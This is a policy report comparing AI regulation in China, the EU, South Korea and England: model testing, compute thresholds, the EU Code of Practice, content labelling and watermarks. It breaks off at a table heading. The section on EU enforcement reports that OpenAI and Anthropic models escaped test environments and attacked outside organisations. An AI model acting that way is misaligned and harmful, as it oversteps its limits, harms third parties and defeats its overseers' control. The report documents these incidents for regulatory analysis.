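### What the authorities enforce

The regulator uses more than providers' own reports. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised government teams that audited Chinese models, mainly for their answers to politically sensitive questions. The Measures also require providers to explain their training data to inspectors on request.

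Public enforcement has been broader. A campaign that began in April 2026 targeted missing filings and registrations, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, for which China has separate rules. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Huawei's app store began checking for filings, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and the AI company Zhipu added checks for conversations in which the user's intent changes over several turns.

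The second phase dealt mainly with what people post. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports 5.61 million deleted items and action against 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. The published examples include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, violent videos aimed at children and disrespectful AI remakes of classic novels. None is openly political, but the authorities chose which examples to publicise.

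Penalties for individual companies can be mild. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a company in Jiangsu province that ran two websites giving users access to several companies' models without doing a security assessment. The authorities warned it and ordered it to fix the problem. A company in Sichuan had to take its chat and image program offline because it lacked both labels and an assessment. Neither company had tested a model and scored below 90 per cent.

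CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. The campaign gives some support to that doubt, since the totals published for its first phase include only one for training data, the removal of nine open-source datasets. An inspector can spot a missing filing number on a phone, but needs the provider's internal records to check whether 4,000 training items meet the consent rule.

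### How Chinese models answer political questions

Academic researchers have tested Chinese models on politics, using their own questions rather than the standard's. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

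The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and some false ones. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

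These refusal rates are not comparable with the standard's 5 per cent limit. Pan and Xu picked many of their questions because Chinese censors had already suppressed the subject, and a provider could put such questions in its must-refuse bank. The models they tested also predate the 2025 standard. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models differed much less, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious about everything.

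Two other papers offer similar evidence. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) gives an example in which the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refused a sensitive question about China but answered a similar one about France.

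*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that contrast in a controlled experiment with newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused much more often when the cities were Chinese than when they were foreign or invented. Whether a request involved organising people mattered more than whether it criticised the government, and the models resisted even mobilisation in the government's favour. In Chinese, they more often deflected requests instead of refusing outright, so counting only refusals would understate how often they withheld help.

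Their comparison between countries was less conclusive. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. But with only four models from each country, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

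Neither team claims that regulation caused the refusals. Training data is another possible cause, since decades of censorship have removed information from the Chinese-language internet. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that language made much less difference than where the model came from, so it is probably not the whole explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before the Measures took effect, had the lowest refusal rate of the four, though its academic origins may also explain that.

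### Censorship tool or general safety baseline

Pan and Xu see the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship, in which private companies restrict content and the state supervises them. The test's design fits that view. Socialist values and discrimination account for 850 of the 1,130 required questions, and they are the only groups that the must-refuse bank and the keyword list of at least 10,000 terms have to cover.

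The standard can also be read as a general safety baseline. It covers discrimination, privacy, defamation and copyright, which would appear on almost any regulator's list. In its introduction to TC260-003, CSET separates such widely recognised risks from those specific to China's "tightly censored" internet. The 2025 standard also requires a complaints channel, parental controls and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. If the provider puts that opt-out in a menu, it must be within four clicks of the main screen. A standard meant only for censorship would have little need for a bank of questions that the model must answer, although an answer that repeats the official line also meets that requirement.

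Both readings are right about part of the standard. The procedure would work with any list of forbidden content, so another government could remove the political entries and keep the question banks, sample sizes and thresholds. But the Chinese version gives political content far more weight than most personal harms. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is a single risk, and the bank needs at least 20 questions on it. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might therefore include only about ten of them. A foreign company would learn very little from a Chinese model's pass rate about whether the model is safe for depressed teenagers.

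## The European Union: duties on the model instead of its use

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no rules for models. Most of the Act still regulates uses. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. A bank's loan classifier is therefore high-risk because of its intended purpose, regardless of the technology behind it.

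A model sold for every job has no specific intended purpose, so the draft did not make clear who had to make it safe. The companies that build products on the model often know too little about it to take on all the duties themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as one reason for the model rules that product makers need to know what a model can and cannot do before they can meet their own obligations. The Commission's other reasons are copyright in the training data and the risk of large-scale harm.

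ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the AI Act. The version they adopted in 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, with duties that apply whatever people use the model for. People disagreed then, and still do, about whether the law should regulate models at all.

### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, an exception that became important in 2026.

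Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a rough test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common estimate of the total is

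operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's internal numbers and the tokens are the words, or pieces of words, in its training text. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out at about 10²³. This is a low bar, since a model of that size can run on a phone.

The test is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields notes that models limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images, don't count even if they exceed the threshold, while a model below it counts if it is general enough. The draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower. The test also includes a criterion about generating content, which brings the EU's category close to generative AI.

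A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely becomes a provider. According to the Commission, that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, and even then the company has to document only its own changes. A hospital that adapts a licensed model to summarise patient records would use far less than that.

### The second threshold and what it misses

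The Act sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk is large-scale harm that is specific to those capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on the model. It can affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

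Take an invented company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

That is above the threshold, but a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would fall below it, at 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests, which the Commission accepts or rejects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computing, test results and the number of users.

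The amount of computing used in training has practical advantages as a trigger. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a company can count the operations without agreeing with the regulator on a test of ability. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Pinsent Masons cites, providers can also be expected to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, because such training takes so much planning.

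But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Pinsent Masons discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek as a challenge to the measure. DeepSeek's V3 model, the base for R1, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as leading American models of its time on many tests. Models can also do better by using more computing for each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

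The number also contains no information about the people using the model. A chatbot far below 10²⁵ can be popular with children.

The threshold also has the opposite problem, because it catches more models each year as computing gets cheaper. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the number of companies making systemic-risk models at "a handful". Half a year later, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models expected the rules to apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the Commission's online text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵.

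### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models and contains four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

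Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

None of the four duties limits what a model may produce. The documentation must include the results of the provider's tests, but Article 53 doesn't require a safety test or set a standard for one. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model could comply with Article 53 even if the model gave dangerous medical advice. In China, the same model would have to pass a test of at least 1,000 questions before a public launch.

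Safety duties begin with Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, deal with Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, deals with Article 55. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta had declined to sign.

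### One model through the Code

If the company with the 400-billion-parameter model follows the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), it first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.

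Next the company identifies the risks. Every provider must assess four, including cyberattacks. The company must also consider which other risks could be systemic, using incident records, research and its knowledge of similar models. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal gang using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and lock the patient records.

The company sets the acceptable levels of risk itself. It divides each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, the first tier might be helping a beginner reuse known attacks, and the second breaking into a well-defended network without human help. In its framework, the company outlines the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company has to justify these choices, but the Code contains no equivalent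 of China's 90 per cent pass rate, so two providers could draw the line for cyberattacks in different places and both comply.

The company determines which tier the model has reached by testing it, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its likelihood and severity. If the model attacks 40 practice networks and fails every time, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate on similar networks is below about 7 per cent (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who tried hundreds of networks could still succeed on some. The Code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, unless the company cannot find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

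If the company decides that the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable, according to CSET. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users type, or release the model only to vetted security firms. It also needs to protect the weights from theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards.

The company puts the results in a report on the model, which it normally gives the AI Office by launch. After launch, the company monitors how people use the model and reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it. It must also report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

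Companies must assign responsibility for these duties internally. The Code separates four jobs: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process is sound. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a legal analysis, offers a checklist for assigning them.

This is close to NIST's cycle of mapping, measuring and managing. The main differences are that the provider must assess certain risks and a regulator sees the results. Because the model has no intended purpose, the Code uses scenarios of harm instead. The provider doesn't need to know everything people will ask its model, because it is looking for a few dangerous abilities.

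### Four compulsory risks and the harms outside them

Every provider that follows the safety chapter must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

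This list has very little in common with the one in China's standard, and it leaves out most of what has gone wrong for ordinary users. None of its four items covers a chatbot that invents an illness in a patient's records, produces a fake nude of a classmate or encourages one teenager to harm themselves.

The Code could still cover such harms. When a provider lists its own risks, it has to consider those to public health and fundamental rights, and the Code's examples include privacy, discrimination and public mental health. A provider could reasonably conclude that emotional dependence among 100 million users is a public health risk. But the Act's definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker chatbots can also make people dependent. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to state clearly that it would apply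 the duties only to risks specific to those capabilities, which would make it even harder to include harms like dependence.

Incident reporting is broader than the assessment. If a model's involvement leads to a person's death, the provider must make a first report to the AI Office within ten days, so a single suicide could oblige a company to report a danger that the Code had not specifically required it to test for.

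Other parts of EU law cover some of the everyday harms. The Act separately requires labels on AI-generated content, and a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent takes effect in December 2026. The high-risk rules will cover uses such as credit scoring. A general chatbot that answers a parent's question about a fever is harder to classify, because its provider can say it isn't meant for medical advice.

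Two American states have also focused on catastrophes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also addresses mass harm from the most capable models. Neither law's definition therefore covers a chatbot that harms its users one at a time.

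### The model rules come first

Under the Act's original timetable, the main high-risk rules and the Commission's powers over models would both start on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk rules but not the enforcement of the model rules.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
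| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The duties on models, which lawmakers added late, are therefore the first of the two to be enforced. A chatbot's provider can already face a fine over how it tested its model for cyberattacks, while the rules for the bank's loan classifier do not apply until the end of 2027. National enforcement was also behind schedule. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was the previous August.

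The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order changes. It can also restrict access to a model and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

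The staff for this work is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began. A year earlier, the experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also wanted better pay and faster hiring because AI companies compete for the same specialists.

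The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55, and describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

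Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test of the new powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents resemble two of the risks that the Code requires developers to assess, cyberattacks and loss of control, though no criminal had asked for the attacks.

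In October, the Commission sent both companies requests about the incidents, and it later asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. Their point applies to every stage of the Code, since the same company sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

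By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at that stage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before launch, so a company could argue that it has no duties yet for an unreleased model. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc notes that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment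 during internal research. That argument is stronger if the company later sells the model than if it never releases it.

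## Labels for AI-generated content in South Korea, the EU and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act also has safety duties for the most capable models, but it keeps them separate from its rules for generative AI. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and defines three classes of AI, each with different duties. A presidential decree and five sets of guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT provide the details.

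### Three classes in one Act

| Class | What puts a system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | It produces text, sound, images, video or similar output | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label the output |
| High-impact AI | It works in a listed field, such as health care, hiring or lending, and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights | Risk management plan, explanations, user protection, human supervision, records |
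| High-performance AI | Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it is state of the art, and it could have widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights | Risk management over the whole life cycle, incident reports |

The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's translation, lists loan assessment as a high-impact use, so a bank's loan classifier could be high-impact. But according to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the ministry's guidelines generally exclude a system if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. The bank might therefore avoid the duties for high-impact AI if its loan officers make the decisions themselves, but not if they approve whatever the classifier recommends.

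Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Korean threshold for high-performance AI counts all the computing used in training. The threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer of the invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have safety duties in the EU but not in South Korea. A developer above the Korean threshold must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it.

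The classes overlap. A chatbot that helps doctors choose treatments could belong to all three.

In this scheme, risk management of the kind NIST describes depends mostly on where people use a system, but the labeling duty applies to every generative product. A provider can meet that duty without knowing how people will use the product. The maker of an image tool can't tell whether a picture will end up in a school newsletter or a fraud, but it knows that the picture is AI-generated. Like the EU's basic duties on models, the labeling duty doesn't limit what the product may produce.

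The Act doesn't call this duty safety. In the official English version from KLRI (2025), a Korean legal research institute, Article 31 on labels is about "transparency", and the word "safety" belongs to Article 32 on high-performance models. The ministry has used the word more loosely. It described watermarks as "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*

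### The harm that labels address

Labels are meant to keep people from mistaking AI-generated content for the real thing. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos with a realistic imitation of the voice of Lei Jun, founder of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The imitated voice complained about traffic jams and holiday schedules, and in some videos it used vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views. A clear label would have shown viewers that Lei hadn't said any of it.

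These labels show that content is AI-generated, not whether it is true. An accurate AI-written summary of a court ruling gets the same label as an invented one, and a lie written by a person gets no label. Labels also do little about sexual deepfakes, which humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake.

### How the marks work and how they disappear

The simplest mark is one that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" beside a chatbot's answer, a logo on a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. People can understand it without special software, but anyone can crop or cut it out. A notice shown only in the app's window is even easier to lose, because it isn't included when the user copies the text or downloads the picture.

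Metadata labels are extra fields that the generator adds when it saves a picture, recording that AI made it and which service was responsible. A social network's software can read those fields at upload and display a label. But a screenshot is a new file without those fields, and converting a file to another format can erase them. Text pasted into an email also loses any file metadata.

A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator can make changes to the pixels that are too faint to see but form a pattern that a detector recognises. The pattern can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may weaken it too much for the detector. In text, the generator has to hide the pattern in its choice of words. One simple design works like this:

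1. Before each token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into a favoured half and an unfavoured half.
2. It slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens and then picks one as usual.
3. Later, a detector with the same key repeats the division and counts how many tokens came from the favoured half.

Unmarked text should contain about 50 per cent favoured tokens. Suppose a watermarked passage of 200 tokens contains 130, or 65 per cent. The standard deviation for unmarked text is

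√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1,

so 130 is more than four standard deviations above the expected 100. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. In a passage of only 20 tokens, 65 per cent means 13 favoured tokens, and about 13 per cent of unmarked passages would have at least that many by chance.

Editing also weakens the evidence. If a student rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the new ones are favoured only by chance, and the count falls to about 115 at best. About one unmarked passage in 50 would score that high, which is too many to justify a teacher accusing anyone. Translating the text or paraphrasing it with an unmarked model can remove the pattern altogether, so the absence of a watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

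### One video under three laws

Suppose a marketing firm uses an AI video tool to make a lifelike clip of a mayor praising a restaurant and posts it on a social network.

In South Korea, the company that offers the tool must label its output. For most output, the company can use either a label that people can perceive or a hidden mark with at least one written or spoken notice. A deepfake, which the Act defines as sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality, must always have a notice that people can perceive. A video can, for example, show a logo throughout, though artistic works can use something less intrusive. A notice on the screen is enough while content stays inside a service, but anything a user downloads or shares must have its own mark.

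The marketing firm has no duty under the Korean Act, because it only uses the tool. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora doesn't have to label them, nor does a film studio that uses AI effects. There is also no legal basis for penalising someone outside the AI business who removes the mark. The social network has no clear duty to keep the mark either, as the lawyer Park Ji-yeon pointed out at a seminar that ZDNet Korea (2026) reported on.

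The EU divides labelling duties between the tool's provider and its deployer, here the marketing firm. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the provider must mark all synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), the deployer must tell viewers that the clip is a deepfake. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, with special treatment for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

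Article 50 covers systems, such as apps and web tools, not the models behind them. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that free and open-source systems are not exempt. The Act is more lenient toward open-source models.

China requires both a visible label and a mark in the metadata. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory, unlike the standard for testing models. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires that if a tool lets users download or copy a clip, the exported file include the visible label. Social networks must check for labels, display them and preserve them, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

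If the marketing firm cropped the label out to fool viewers, it would itself break the Chinese rules. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains that nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

| | South Korea | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label | The company offering the AI service | The provider marks, the deployer labels | The company offering the AI service |
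| What | All generative output | Marks on all synthetic output; labels on deepfakes and some text on public matters | Text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes |
| How visibly | Visible label, or hidden mark plus a notice; deepfakes always perceptible | Hidden mark on everything; clear disclosure for deepfakes and the text concerned | Visible label and hidden mark |
| Platforms | No clear duty | No duty under Article 50 | Must check for labels and keep them |

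RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) notes that the United Kingdom has no legal duty to label AI content. In March 2026 the government announced an AI labelling taskforce to propose best practice. The taskforce's interim report was due that autumn, according to techUK's *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright*.

### The first months of compliance

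Chinese companies adjusted their products as soon as the rules took effect. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu's chatbot began to display an "AI-generated" notice and to add a disclaimer to any text that users copied. Copying text is one of the easiest ways to lose a label, and the disclaimer prevents this unless the user deletes it.

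Korean companies have had more trouble working out what to do. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). One complaint is that companies gain little from a hidden watermark if they must also give a notice. Another is that the duty falls on companies that build services on someone else's model, although the model's developer is better placed to add a watermark.

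One bill proposed by members of the National Assembly would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service companies for visible ones. Another would exempt simple editing such as colour correction (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The EU already exempts standard editing. The ministry planned a December public hearing on its own reforms.

Korean companies also face little risk from mistakes so far. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has said it won't impose any for at least the first year. Lawyers disagree about whether it can order corrections in the meantime. Eichen writes that it can, but according to a guide from Shin & Kim, the grace period applies to corrective orders too.

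The EU's fines are far higher. The maximum for large companies is at least €15 million, the same as under the model rules. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, sets out how to comply and offers deployers an optional EU icon. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content*, the code has since been found formally adequate, so companies can use it to demonstrate compliance.

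In August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. Critics objected that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that discussions with major providers had led to a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

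Outsiders can't easily settle such arguments. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that they have no independent way to test providers' claims about their own watermarks. It calls for common test methods and third-party audits. Until those exist, a regulator can more easily confirm that a company has a watermark than find out how often the detector misses marked text or flags human writing.

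### What labels do to readers' beliefs

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which a nationally representative sample of British adults rated information as less accurate when it had an AI label. The effect was much the same for one-sided and balanced texts, and the label had few wider effects.

Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. The two results are compatible, since a reader can trust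 a text a little less and still find its argument convincing. But both come from surveys, and people scrolling through a feed may not notice a label.

Labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the same people became more receptive to false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. They apparently judged whether a claim was true by whether its image was labelled. A study that tested labels only on misleading AI images would have missed both side effects, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) identifies this limitation in earlier research.

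According to research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels that warn of possible harm discourage people from sharing misinformation more effectively than labels that give only the origin. The Korean, European and Chinese rules mainly concern origin. A generator can attach an origin label automatically, but someone would have to judge each post to apply a harm label.

### Deceivers who do not label

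People who want to deceive others can avoid labels by cropping out a logo, paraphrasing a text or running an open model on their own computer with the watermark switched off. No labelling law prevents this, and the side effects above suggest that such laws could even help deceivers, because people who get used to labels may trust unlabelled fakes more.

The reply is that labels are still useful for pictures from everyone except determined deceivers. Most people who make AI pictures aren't trying to fool anyone, but their pictures can mislead when strangers repost them without context. A mark that stays with the file lets a newsroom or platform recognise later that the picture is AI-generated. It may also help them catch careless deceivers who use a mainstream tool and don't remove its mark. China's rules fit this argument best because they require platforms to look for the marks.

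However, in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *Unspectacular Feed* cites, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. That gives even honest companies a reason to leave labels off if their competitors do.

Anthropic's watermark is also of limited use for tracing, because it contains nothing that identifies a person, organisation or conversation. Investigators with a scam letter might learn that Claude probably helped to write it, but they would need other evidence to find out who asked for it.

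## England: product safety standards for generative AI in schools

England's Department for Education has described what a chatbot should do when a pupil asks it to write their entire homework, whereas a labelling law would allow this as long as the homework carried a label. The department published its "product safety expectations" for generative AI in schools on 22 January 2025. In a revised version of 19 January 2026, it renamed them "standards" and added four sections.

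### Guidance without an inspector

The current text, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), is mainly for companies that develop educational technology or supply it to schools and colleges. Schools can also use it to judge a product before buying. The text is guidance, so it carries no penalties for suppliers that ignore it.

Ministers have described the standards inconsistently. In a parliamentary answer that January, junior education minister Bailey called them safeguards that developers "must meet" (*Schools*, 2026). By April, Bailey was calling them expectations that products "should meet" (*Primary Education*, 2026), which is more accurate.

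Suppliers have no legal duty to meet the standards, but they must obey data protection and equality law, and the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search live websites or let users share content with one another. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* notes that schools in England have also had a statutory duty since 2016 to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring. This duty gives schools a legal reason to want products that meet the standards.

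### Giving the product a purpose

The department begins by asking for what a general chatbot lacks, an intended purpose. Suppliers should state who the product is for, including the learners' age and any special educational needs, and which subject it covers. They then choose one or more of eight use cases:

1. content creation and delivery, such as lesson plans
2. personalised learning and accessibility
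3. assessment and analytics, such as automated marking
4. digital assistants, including tutors and chatbots
5. research and writing aids
6. learner engagement and interaction
7. administration and management
8. other, with an explanation.

The choice helps determine which standards apply, though the main dividing line is whether pupils use the product themselves.

| Standards | Products covered | Use cases named |
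|---|---|---|
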